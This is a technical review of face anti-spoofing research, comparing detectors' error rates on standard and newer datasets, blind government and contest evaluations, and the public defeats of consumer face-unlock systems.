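Since 2019 most researchers have used the same test, called MICO or OCIM after the initials of its four datasets: MSU-MFSD, Idiap's Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. They train a detector on three of the datasets, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set once. Then they average the four HTERs. The detector is not supposed to learn from the test dataset, and methods designed for this situation are called domain generalisation. Domain adaptation is easier, because the developer has some data from the new setting, often without labels.

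MADDG, the 2019 method that founded this line of work, used adversarial alignment. One network turns each face into a list of numbers, called features. A classifier uses the features to separate real from fake, while a second classifier, the discriminator, tries to work out which dataset the image came from. In its basic form, training adjusts the feature network to reduce

L = L_fake − λ × L_dataset

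where L_fake is the error in separating real from fake, L_dataset is the discriminator's error and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the network for making the discriminator fail. If the discriminator can't tell the datasets apart, the features should contain little trace of the camera or the room. MADDG had an average HTER of 23.09%.

SSDG, from 2020, trains a detector to group the live faces from all three datasets into one cluster, but to keep the attacks in a separate cluster for each dataset. It does this because live faces are fairly similar everywhere, while a print from one laboratory may have little in common with a phone screen in another. The best-known version, SSDG-R, has an average error rate of 11.29%.

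Most of that gain came from a better network rather than a better training method. SSDG-R uses ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. With a network like MADDG's, the same method averages 20.8%. *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on the same ResNet-18. Simply pooling the three datasets gave an average HTER of 17.2%, while adversarial alignment and SSDG's clustering both gave 17.9%. That difference is smaller than the variation within a training run, so neither method had a measurable benefit.

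Sun and colleagues explain that alignment covers only the datasets used in training, so a fourth dataset won't necessarily align with them. Their method, SA-FAS, keeps the datasets apart in the feature space but trains the network so that one boundary between real and fake works for all of them. It averaged 14.3% in the same comparison.

### Simulated fakes and pretrained networks

Another remedy is to add the missing variety to the training data artificially. FAS-Aug alters training images in eight ways. Some imitate ordinary bad photography, such as a shaking hand or low resolution, and leave the label unchanged. Others add the colour distortion of a printer or the moiré pattern of a screen, and change the label to fake. This teaches the network to treat moiré, but not blur alone, as evidence of an attack.

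Synthetic data is a weak substitute for real recordings, though. In *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained only on synthetic data had an average HTER of 21.41% on the four MICO datasets, compared with 9.09% when trained on three real datasets.

The largest gains came with large pretrained networks. FLIP, from 2023, adapts CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and averages 3.01%. I-FAS, from 2025, connects an image network to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce a verdict and a one-sentence explanation. It averages 1.33%. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAR-FAS, which can also use older tools while examining a face, including an LBP filter and an edge detector. TAR-FAS averages 1.30%.

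| Method | Year | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average HTER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MADDG | 2019 | 17.69 | 24.50 | 22.19 | 27.98 | 23.09 |
| SSDG-R | 2020 | 7.38 | 10.44 | 11.71 | 15.61 | 11.29 |
| SA-FAS | 2023 | 5.95 | 8.78 | 6.58 | 10.00 | 7.83 |
| FLIP | 2023 | 4.95 | 0.54 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 3.01 |
| I-FAS | 2025 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| TAR-FAS | 2026 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 1.30 |

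These rows are not fully comparable. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists FLIP among the methods that also trained on CelebA-Spoof, a much larger collection. Adding CelebA-Spoof to the training data for the paper's own detector cut its average from 3.74% to 2.35%.

A detector's pretraining seems to matter more than its size. Kim and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same design and found an average error of 15.79% with ordinary image pretraining and 4.84% with CLIP pretraining. Larger versions of the same network brought little improvement.

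Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, compared 15 pretrained networks and found a much smaller advantage for CLIP, whose average AUC was 95.4% against 94.0% for the ordinary transformer. The best of the 15 was a version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, so training on language is not essential.

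General visual features aren't enough either. When Ibrahim and colleagues froze the newer DINOv3 and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, the average HTER was 24.62%, slightly worse than MADDG's. Allowing small adjustments inside the network reduced the average to 10.85%.

### Using the test answers

Feng and colleagues set their threshold at the point where the two error rates are equal on the test set, so their HTER is an equal error rate (EER). This makes a detector look better than it would in use, because an operator has no labelled examples of future attacks with which to set the threshold. A new camera that raised every score equally would leave the EER unchanged, but in the 2013 study the same shift would have counted as a failure. An operator could use scores from early users, nearly all of them genuine, to limit false rejections, but those scores wouldn't show how many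 attacks get through.

It is hard to say how common the practice is, because there seems to be no systematic count and the rules vary from paper to paper:

- Costa-Pazo and colleagues built an evaluation framework that takes the threshold from a separate development set.
- *Deep Transfer Across Domains for Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) also uses a development set, but MSU-MFSD has none, so its authors set aside half of the test set for the purpose.
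- *Hyperbolic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every dataset.
- Feng and colleagues use the test set and cite an earlier paper for the rule.
- Ibrahim and colleagues use a validation set but don't specify which dataset it comes from.
- Yusuf and colleagues freeze the threshold before the final test, but they use labelled development data from the target dataset to decide which version of the detector to keep.
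- Zhang and colleagues give no rule in their description of the metrics.

None of the four papers from 2026 clearly sets its threshold on the training datasets alone, as de Freitas Pereira and colleagues did.

A related shortcut is better documented. Developers save a snapshot of a network after each pass through the training data. According to Sun and colleagues, the convention is to report the snapshot with the lowest error on the test set. They retrained several methods and averaged the last ten snapshots instead. Their comparison includes SSAN-R, which mixes visual styles from different datasets during training, and PatchNet, which learns from small patches of the face.

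| Method | Best snapshot on the test set: average HTER (%) | Last ten snapshots: average HTER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SSDG-R | 11.3 | 20.5 |
| SSAN-R | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| PatchNet | 10.9 | 28.9 |
| SA-FAS | 7.8 | 14.1 |

Errors nearly doubled or rose even more, and PatchNet went from slightly better than SSDG-R to much worse. Judging by the last ten snapshots may be a little harsh, since a careful developer could stop training earlier by watching a tuning set from the training data. Still, the published ranking depended heavily on information that no operator has. Sun and colleagues concluded that the problem is "far less-solved than expected".

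Averages also don't show how much some detectors' scores vary between frames of the same video. Kim and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 detector on five frames from one CASIA-FASD video of a live person. It estimated the probability that the face was live as 0.97, 0.33, 0.52, 0.17 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept the person in three frames and reject them in two, although only their pose and expression had changed. FLIP accepted all five frames, though one scored only 0.54.

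### How much of the progress is real?

Much of the improvement is real. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and its average across the four datasets rose from 84.4% for MADDG to 95.3% for SSDG-R, 99.2% for FLIP and 99.5% for I-FAS. This means the chance that a random genuine face looks more suspicious than a random fake fell from about 16% to 0.5%. Choosing the best snapshot can inflate AUC too, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gain.

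Yusuf and colleagues ran a close modern counterpart of the 2013 experiment, training their detector on one MICO dataset at a time and testing it on each of the others. When trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD, it had an HTER of 4.63%, compared with 48% to 61% for the three older detectors. In the other direction, it had 13.13%, compared with 47% to 51% in 2013. They used labelled target data to select the model, which makes the new figures look better than they should, but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. Across all twelve pairs, the average HTER was 11.36%, and the worst was 20.10%, when the detector was trained on CASIA-FASD and tested on OULU-NPU.

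Tests with only two training datasets show a similar improvement. Feng and colleagues trained on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. Their HTERs were 8.29% and 12.11%, while several methods from 2020 and 2021 had 30% or more on both. The test-set threshold can't explain this either, because the AUC on CASIA-FASD was 97.1%, compared with about 71% for the version of SSDG in the same comparison. But the detector still relied heavily on variety in its training data. With a third training dataset, its errors on the same two targets fell to 4.49% and 7.35%. Yusuf and colleagues had 2.59% and 8.06% with only two training datasets.

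These results all come from datasets released between 2012 and 2017, which contain only printed photos and screen replays. Replay-Attack's screens were an early iPad and an iPhone 3GS from 2009. Researchers have also been comparing methods on the same four test sets for seven years, so they have had many chances to keep whatever happens to work on those sets.

### What happens on newer datasets

Kim and colleagues trained detectors on all four MICO datasets and tested them on two newer ones. FLIP's HTER rose from an average of 3.01% on MICO to 10.73% on CelebA-Spoof and 28.54% on SiW-Mv2, which includes masks and makeup. Their own detector, which averages several predictions for each image, had an HTER of 1.76% on MICO, 8.47% on CelebA-Spoof and 26.70% on SiW-Mv2. FLIP's AUC on SiW-Mv2 was only 79.5%, which means that much of its error came from ranking real and spoofed faces in the wrong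 order, and a better threshold would not have fixed that.

Two years later, the detector that Yusuf and colleagues trained on three of the old datasets had an HTER of 10.74% on CelebA-Spoof. It accepted 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of genuine faces. The best earlier method in their comparison had an HTER of 13.74% but a very slightly higher AUC.

Zhang and colleagues trained on CelebA-Spoof and tested on eleven other datasets. TAR-FAS had an average half total error rate (HTER) of 7.54%, compared with 11.30% for I-FAS and 18.73% for FLIP. Its HTER ranged from 0% on CASIA-FASD to 17.97% on HiFiMask, a dataset of realistic masks.

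The eleven datasets include the four from MICO, so results on those four can be compared across setups that differ mainly in training data. TAR-FAS averages 1.3% error when it is tested on each of those four after training on the other three, and 6.5% when it trains on CelebA-Spoof alone. For I-FAS the figures are 1.3% and 7.7%. Training on CelebA-Spoof gave worse results even though it has far more people than the old datasets combined. The old datasets may resemble one another in their cameras, screens and recording style, in which case the usual MICO test overstates how well detectors work on new datasets.

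New kinds of attack can't explain the difference, because the four old datasets contain only print and screen attacks, and CelebA-Spoof has plenty of both. TAR-FAS had an HTER of 1.91% on OULU-NPU after training on the other old datasets and 14.45% after training on CelebA-Spoof.

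## Does a detector catch kinds of attack it has never seen?

The tests in the previous section changed the camera, the room and the people, but most of the fakes were still prints and screens. A new kind of fake is a harder problem. Suppose a detector gives a picture one point each for printing dots, moiré and a flat shape, and raises an alarm at two points. A blurry new camera might hide the dots, so that every print scores only one. The operator can fix this by lowering the threshold, though this will cause some more false alarms. But a silicone mask has none of these features, so it scores zero, like a live face, and no threshold can separate the two.

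Most detectors are two-class classifiers trained on examples of live faces and fakes. They can use any difference between the two groups, so in practice they learn to label a face as fake when it has the marks of the particular fakes in their training data.

*Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two degrees of novelty. Designers may know about an attack that is absent from the training data and be able to prepare for it, or they may never have thought of it. Public tests mostly measure the first case, because whoever builds the test has to think of the attack and usually publishes it. Detectors therefore probably do somewhat better on these tests than they would against an attack nobody had thought of.

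### Modelling only live faces

One response is to train a one-class detector, which learns only from live faces and rejects anything too different from them. This is attractive because attackers can always invent another artefact, while live faces stay much the same.

A common version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Developers train it only on live faces, so it should rebuild those well and everything else badly. The detector rejects a face if

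‖x − x̂‖² > T

where x is the original picture, x̂ is the rebuilt one and T is the threshold.

One-class training, in which the detector learns only from live faces, can lead to errors in both directions. The detector may reject a live face in odd lighting because it is unlike anything in the training data. It may also accept a good mask that looks more like a typical live face than many live faces do. This training also leaves out anything the detector could have learned from known fakes.

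Liu and colleagues compared several detectors on three older datasets, each time leaving one type of print or replay attack out of the training data. A one-class support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, had an average AUC of about 78%, compared with 88.6% for a two-class one. But on the hardest type, the printed photos in MSU-MFSD, the two-class detector's AUC was 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing, while the one-class detector's was 64.8%. The two detectors used different texture features, which may explain some of the difference, but the results fit the idea that training on known fakes helps on average and sometimes misleads.

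A newer one-class detector did better at catching attacks but rejected many genuine images. Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, describe an autoencoder that West Virginia University entered in an international contest. Its best version accepted only 0.9% of attack images, across nine kinds of attack, but rejected 19% of genuine ones. Some of those rejections may have been failures to find the face, which the contest counted as errors. A service that can send one customer in five to a human reviewer might accept that rejection rate, but a phone maker could not.

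### Leaving out one kind at a time

The main alternative is to train on many kinds of fake and hope the next kind resembles some of them. Researchers test this by leaving one kind out of the training data. Early tests covered few kinds of fake. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) describes the one for the SiW dataset, which involves training a detector on prints and testing it on screens, then doing the reverse.

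Liu and colleagues built the SiW-M dataset to widen the test to 13 kinds of attack: prints, replays, five kinds of mask or dummy head, three kinds of makeup, and three attacks that cover only part of the face. For prints and replays, they kept videos that had fooled an existing detector. In each of 13 runs, they trained on 12 kinds of attack and 80% of the live videos, then tested on the remaining kind and on live videos of other people. They set the threshold on the training data and kept it fixed for the tests.

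Their detector, the Deep Tree Network, sorts faces into groups before judging them. At each fork in the tree it computes

φ(x) = (x − μ) · v

where x is a list of features from the picture, μ is their average, and v is the direction in which the training fakes at that fork vary most. A negative result sends the face left and a positive one sends it right. After three forks the face reaches one of eight endpoints, each with its own classifier. A new mask should end up among the known fakes it most resembles. The sorting does help. With funny-eye glasses as the missing attack, the average of the two error rates was 19.3%, compared with 26.6% when the program chose the endpoint at random.

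The table compares the tree with an LBP texture detector and with the network that accompanied SiW in 2018, retrained with the same labels as the tree. The last column gives the tree's equal error rate (EER).

| Kind left out of training | LBP: attacks accepted (%) | 2018 network: attacks accepted (%) | Tree: attacks accepted (%) | Tree: genuine rejected (%) | Tree: EER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
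| Replay | 19.1 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Print | 15.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| Half mask | 40.8 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 29.3 | 14.4 |
| Silicone mask | 20.3 | 18.2 | 24.5 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| Transparent mask | 70.3 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 26.5 |
| Paper mask | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Mannequin head | 4.6 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Obfuscation makeup | 96.9 | 100.0 | 73.2 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| Impersonation makeup | 35.3 | 18.0 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
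| Cosmetic makeup | 11.3 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Funny-eye glasses | 53.3 | 91.8 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| Paper glasses | 58.5 | 72.2 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| Partial paper | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 8.8 |
| Average | 32.8 | 38.3 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 |

The tree accepted 17.1% of attacks on average, but almost no kind was close to that average. It accepted 1% or less of the attacks of five kinds, and more than half of the transparent masks and obfuscation makeup (makeup meant to hide the wearer's identity).

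The results also show two kinds of failure. The 2018 network accepted 91.8% of the funny-eye glasses, yet its EER on them was 21.4%. Its scores still separated most of these fakes from live faces, but the threshold was in the wrong place. With obfuscation makeup, it accepted every attack and had an EER of 72.3%. It tended to score people in disguise as more genuine than people without one, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

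Makeup attacks are hard to detect because the face underneath is live, with real depth, movement and a pulse. Whether makeup counts as an attack also depends on intent, which a camera can't record. The ISO/IEC standard, as quoted by Ngan and colleagues, defines a presentation attack as a presentation made "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". SiW-M includes even cosmetic makeup as an attack, and a detector that learns to flag it will also flag customers who wear it every day.

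### What foundation models add

A model like CLIP was probably trained on pictures of masks, wigs and mannequins. A developer can use it zero-shot, without training it on any anti-spoofing data, by checking whether a picture better matches "a real face" or "a fake face". *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using pretrained models this directly remains difficult. Words can describe the edge of a photo or a moiré pattern, but they are poor at describing a slightly wrong reflection or a slightly distorted face shape. Developers therefore train the models further on known fakes, which makes detection partly dependent on known attacks again.

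Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, start from the hypothesis that many new attacks are new combinations of familiar clues. A silicone mask, for instance, may combine a stiff shape, odd reflections and altered skin texture, and each of these clues might also occur in a print or on a screen. They keep CLIP's image network fixed and add eight small sets of learned numbers, called primitives, at each of four depths in the network. Each primitive gathers evidence from the parts of the picture that match it. The detector then combines the evidence as

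c = Σ βᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the evidence from primitive i, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1 and depend on the picture. It computes one such sum for "real" and one for "fake", and uses them to decide which class the face fits better.

Their test is harder than the one from 2019. They trained on a single old dataset of prints and screens, then tested on SiW-Mv2, the successor to SiW-M. SiW-Mv2 has 915 attack videos of 14 kinds and 785 genuine videos, according to *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026). This meant that the cameras and the kinds of attack changed together, and the detectors had seen only two broad kinds of fake, compared with twelve in the 2019 test. The half total error rates (HTER) below can't be compared directly with the 2019 results.

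| Method | Trained on CASIA-FASD | Trained on Replay-Attack | Trained on MSU-MFSD | Trained on OULU-NPU | Average HTER (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LBP texture | 43.8 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| FoundPAD | 45.1 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| MVPFAS | 27.2 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| MEFAS | 13.7 | 41.2 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 31.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10.1 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 25.6 | 22.3 |

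The last four methods all adapt pretrained foundation models, but their average errors range from 22% to 49%, and FoundPAD did no better than the old texture method. A foundation model can evidently help a great deal, but it doesn't always. Even the best average is far above the 1% to 3% errors that similar models reach on the four old datasets.

The 10.1% error after training on CASIA-FASD is the most encouraging result. The error was below 3% for most of the 14 kinds of attack, including masks, which the detector had never seen. Obfuscation and cosmetic makeup were the hardest. CASIA-FASD may prepare a detector better than the other datasets do, since its bent photos and cut-out eyes look a little like masks and partial attacks, and MEFAS also did by far its best after training on it. But Jiang and colleagues also used this same test to choose the number of primitives. With four or twelve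 primitives instead of eight, the error was about 16% or 17%, and with a smaller version of CLIP it was 23%. The average error after training on the other three datasets, about 26%, is probably a better guide to what an operator should expect.

### NIST's blind test

NIST's 2023 test, which kept its images private, was the large blind evaluation of its time. It tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still images. NIST didn't control what the developers trained on, so some of them may have prepared for every kind of attack in the test. The test therefore measured how well products cope when the attacker doesn't announce a method, which is slightly different from how well they generalise to new kinds of attack.

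After seeing the results, NIST named only the kinds of attack that several developers detected well. The table shows the impersonation results with each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images. The last column shows the results for four algorithms combined.

| Attack | Images | Best: attacks missed (%) | Tenth best (%) | Four combined (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Print or screen, frame visible | 1,417 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
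| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2 | 42 | 0.6 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13 | 59 | 10 |

Four algorithms missed none of the ordinary prints and screens. On type 4 attacks, the best algorithm missed 13%, and no algorithm could reduce its misses to 1% without rejecting at least 20% of genuine images. A buyer could also end up with a poor algorithm, since more than half of the 82 missed about 90% or more of type 1 attacks.

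One result from the evasion test suggests that preparing for a specific attack matters more than general skill at detection. Two algorithms from Kakao Brain, a Korean company, missed 0% and 2% of type 5 attacks, while the best algorithm from any other developer missed 34%. They had no such lead on most other attacks. NIST doesn't report how the two algorithms were built, but an obvious explanation is that Kakao Brain had examples of similar attacks and the other developers did not.

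### When the frame is out of view

The ordinary print and screen images usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the holder's hands, but the zoomed images did not. Ngan and colleagues report that errors rose across the algorithms, sometimes a lot. An algorithm from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed none of the ordinary attacks but fell out of the top ten on the zoomed ones, where the tenth-best algorithm missed about 6%. In the evasion test, an algorithm from the American company Aware missed 8% of the ordinary attacks and 31% of the zoomed ones. At least one evasion detector improved, from missing 47% to missing 30%.

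We would expect this if many detectors relied on the edge of the tablet, the same shortcut that probably helped the first deep networks. The edge is worth using, but it reflects how people usually hold up a fake and is unrelated to how a screen differs from skin. The best algorithms still missed only 0.5% to 1% of zoomed impersonation attacks, so the face itself contained enough evidence to detect nearly all of them. Detectors that had relied on the edge were worse at finding that evidence.

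Zooming in is also a much smaller change than a new kind of attack. Everyone involved already knew about prints and screens, and the fakes were made of the same materials. A developer who tested only on ordinary images would have seen a perfect score in both cases.

### What combining detectors gains

Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four algorithms and applied a threshold to the total. This helps when the algorithms make different mistakes, since three may give a very suspicious score to a mask that the fourth scores as genuine. For impersonation, the combination missed 0.4% of type 1 attacks, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm. For type 4, it only reduced misses from 13% to 10%, so the four algorithms probably made mistakes on many of the same images.

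The gains for evasion were larger but less consistent. A different set of four algorithms reduced the misses on type 4 from 62% to 26%, and on type 7 from 14% to 1.7%. But on zoomed prints and screens it missed 15%, while the best single algorithm missed 6%. NIST chose both sets from algorithms that had done well on these same images, so a buyer choosing beforehand would probably gain less.

### LivDet-Face in 2021 and 2024

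LivDet-Face, a contest run by universities and research institutes, supplies no training data. In 2021 the organisers gave teams at most two examples of each kind of attack, and none of high-quality 3D masks or replayed videos. In their review of the competitions, Yu and colleagues blame that year's high error rates partly on three new kinds of attack that public datasets covered poorly or not at all. The 2024 contest used 15,277 attack images, up from 589 in 2021, and added projections of a face onto a flat screen or a blank 3D mask.

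The table gives the share of attack images accepted at a threshold that the organisers fixed in advance. Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute, won in 2021. The 2024 winner was anonymous, and the runner-up, IDLiveFace, came from the company ID R&D.

| Kind of attack | 2021 winner (%) | 2024 winner (%) | 2024 runner-up (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Printed photo | 0 (low quality), 24 (high quality) | 12.7 | 2.4 |
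| Screen | 45 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| Low-quality 3D mask | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| High-quality 3D mask | 14.3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Silicone mask | 16.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Projection, flat | – | 35.1 | 0 |
| Projection, on a 3D mask | – | 5.0 | 0 |
| Genuine images rejected | 15.3 | 1.3 | 10.6 |

Detectors improved considerably between the two contests. Both contests used 141 images of silicone masks, very likely the same ones. The best entry in 2021 accepted 16% of them and the winner in 2024 accepted none. The overall averages are harder to compare because more than half of the attack images in 2024 were screen replays.

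Surprisingly, the 2024 winner accepted far more printed photos, the oldest attack in the field, than high-quality masks, which the organisers had kept secret. It also accepted over a third of the flat projections, while seven of the other eight entries accepted 4% or less. Those seven also rejected between 11% and 98% of genuine images, so some of them simply tended to reject any image, real or fake. The entry that rejected 98% came from the University of Ljubljana, whose team had trained its network on 3DMAD, a dataset of masks of 17 people. The live faces in the contest were presumably too different from that data for the network to classify them as genuine.

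Other types of sensor also miss some attacks. The only hardware system in the contest, from the German company Dermalog, used a thermal camera. It rejected none of the 33 genuine presentations and accepted none of the prints or silicone masks. It accepted five of the 80 attacks, all of them 3D masks. Igene and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the testers having warmed the masks to body temperature.

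### The same problem with irises

Iris recognition identifies people by the pattern in the coloured ring around the pupil. Attackers can show the camera a printed iris or wear a patterned contact lens. The LivDet organisers have also run a contest for detecting these attacks since 2013. The archive record of *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (2021) includes summaries of three editions of the iris contest.

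The program that won the 2017 contest accepted 14.7% of attacks and rejected 3.4% of genuine irises. The 2020 contest added irises shown on a screen, prosthetic eyes and the eyes of dead people. The best entry that year accepted 59.1% of attacks and rejected 0.46% of genuine irises. Such a low rejection rate suggests its threshold was lenient, and a stricter one would have caught more attacks. The average of the two error rates, which partly corrects for this, rose from 9% in 2017 to 30% in 2020.

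In 2023 the organisers added irises made by an image generator, and the best average error rate was 37%, or 22% if every kind of attack counted equally. Each contest was deliberately harder than the one before, so these figures don't show that iris detectors got worse. Even so, detectors had six years to improve on prints and contact lenses and did not gain enough general ability to offset a few new kinds of attack.

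## How quickly did defences fail once they were in use?

Contest organisers decide which fakes a detector will face, but anyone who buys a product can try whatever fakes they like on it, as often as they like. The dates of release and first defeat are public for four well-known face login systems on laptops and phones.

| Defence | Released | First public defeat | Time between | What fooled it | Kind of evidence |
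|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo laptop login | January 2008 | December 2008 | 11 months | Photos | Security advisory, later a public demonstration |
| Android Face Unlock | Autumn 2011 | November 2011 | Under a month | Photo on a screen | Video from a technology site |
| Android blink check | July 2012 | Summer 2012 | Weeks | Edited photos | Informal demonstrations |
| Apple Face ID | November 2017 | November 2017 | About a week | Custom-made mask | Demonstrations by a security company |

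Lenovo (2008) announced its first consumer laptops with face recognition on 3 January 2008. Asus and Toshiba sold similar software, which let owners log in to Windows by looking at the webcam. In December, *Vulnerability in Face Recognition Authentication Mechanism of Lenovo-Asus-Toshiba Laptops* (2008), by the Vietnamese security group Bkis, reported that the group's researchers had got past all three products at their highest security settings.

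The attack started from ordinary pictures of the owner. Nguyen (2009), in *Your face is NOT your password*, rated the attack's success rate as high against Lenovo's software, even without trying many altered versions of a picture. Against Asus and Toshiba, the researchers needed colour images, and the success rate without repeated attempts was medium for Asus and low for Toshiba. Nguyen believed the makers already knew about the problem and had reduced it without solving it. He advised them to remove the feature.

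Google released Face Unlock with Android 4.0 in autumn 2011. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau soon published a video in which a photo on one phone's screen unlocked another phone. Google had warned users during setup that the feature was less secure than a PIN. In 2012 it added an optional blink check, and within weeks people got past it with edited photos that appeared to blink.

Face ID projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and measures its depth, so a flat photo won't unlock the phone. About a week after the iPhone X went on sale, Bkav, the Bkis researchers' company, showed a custom-made mask unlocking one. Making the mask took careful work and detailed knowledge of one person's face, and the only evidence that it worked was Bkav's own demonstrations.

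### What the time to first defeat measures

Face ID was defeated faster than the laptop software, but it was much harder to fool. An attacker could fool the laptop software with pictures collected from social media, while the Face ID attack needed a mask made for one particular owner. The time to first defeat depends heavily on how many people are trying. A new iPhone attracts security researchers from its first day on sale, but few people may have cared about a webcam login in early 2008.

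Bkis researched for four months before publishing, so it probably began more than half a year after Lenovo's announcement. The 11 months therefore include a long period when perhaps nobody was looking for a weakness. The dates also cover only public defeats, and a thief who found the weakness earlier would have had no reason to announce it.

A single success doesn't show how often an attack works either. MITRE's *CVE-2009-0655*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, records that someone with physical access to a Lenovo laptop could log in with a "plain image" of the user. That establishes a flaw, but calculating an APCER (the share of attacks that the detector wrongly accepts) requires counts of both successful and failed attempts.

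### Phones that accepted printed photos

Consumer organisations have tested many more products, though with a simpler attack. In 2019 the Dutch association Consumentenbond reported that a photo of the owner had unlocked 42 of the 110 phones it tried (38%). In 2023 its British counterpart Which? reported that printed photos had unlocked 19 of 48 recent models (40%). The oldest attack in the field therefore still worked on many new phones, though the two results don't establish a trend because the groups tested different phones.

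By then, printed photos were nearly a solved problem in the laboratory, where the best algorithms in the NIST test missed none of the ordinary ones. A phone maker also has an easier task than most developers of face anti-spoofing software, because it chooses the camera and can train the detector on its pictures.

A detector has been outpaced if it stopped the attacks known at its release and then failed against a new one. Most of these phones don't fit that description, because printed photos were already in the first public benchmark in 2010. Other phones passed the same consumer tests, so a working defence was available. The makers of the phones that failed had either left it out or installed something much weaker. Cost is a likely reason, since a depth sensor adds parts to every phone. Another is that Android's rules allow a weak face unlock for convenience, as long as more sensitive apps,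 such as banking apps, can't rely on it.

The laptops and the first version of Face Unlock also failed against an attack that was well known when they were released. The blink check is a less clear case. It stopped ordinary still photos, but researchers already knew that a video of a blinking person would pass. Face ID comes closest to having been outpaced. Apple had prepared it for masks, and Bkav's researchers designed a mask specifically to get past it. This was an adaptive attack, though the general kind of attack was already familiar.

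This distinction affects any estimate of how fast attackers gain ground. Counting all 19 phones in the Which? tests as defeats by improving fakes would overstate the attackers' progress, because a printed photo on a sheet of paper fooled the phones.

### The 2024 government test

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two larger tests at its Maryland Test Facility. The first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), had a liveness track that covered 15 passive systems and six active ones, which issue a challenge. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a group of 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks.

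DHS wanted both error rates below 3% and asked suppliers to aim for a BPCER (the share of genuine attempts wrongly rejected) of 1%. It looked at the worst results across phones and kinds of attack as well as the averages. Two passive and two active systems missed no attacks. One system missed 88% of attacks with prints and screens, although the median was 2%.

Few systems combined security with convenience. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one of the two perfect passive systems exceeded the limit for rejecting genuine users on all three phones. The other, from ID R&D, met the limit on two Android phones but not on an iPhone 14. None of the active systems met it. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, their BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. Active systems had an error rate of 20% for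 people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults.

These errors add up when a service combines liveness detection with document checks and face matching. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a DHS analysis of 3,024 possible combinations of such products. The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. SAIC's laboratory carries out tests for DHS, and the company sells testing services, so it has an interest in pointing out how unreliable untested products are.

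### The 2025 round

The second test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), covered 12 passive and six active systems in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, from the American company Paravision, met the APCER threshold. It had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Paravision says the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times as high, which would be about 14%.

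Identy's active system missed no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit for active systems. Idemia's active system met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%.

| | RIVTD | RIVR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passive systems tested | 15 | 12 |
| Passive systems that missed no attacks | 2 | 0 |
| Passive systems within the BPCER limit | 9 | 8 |
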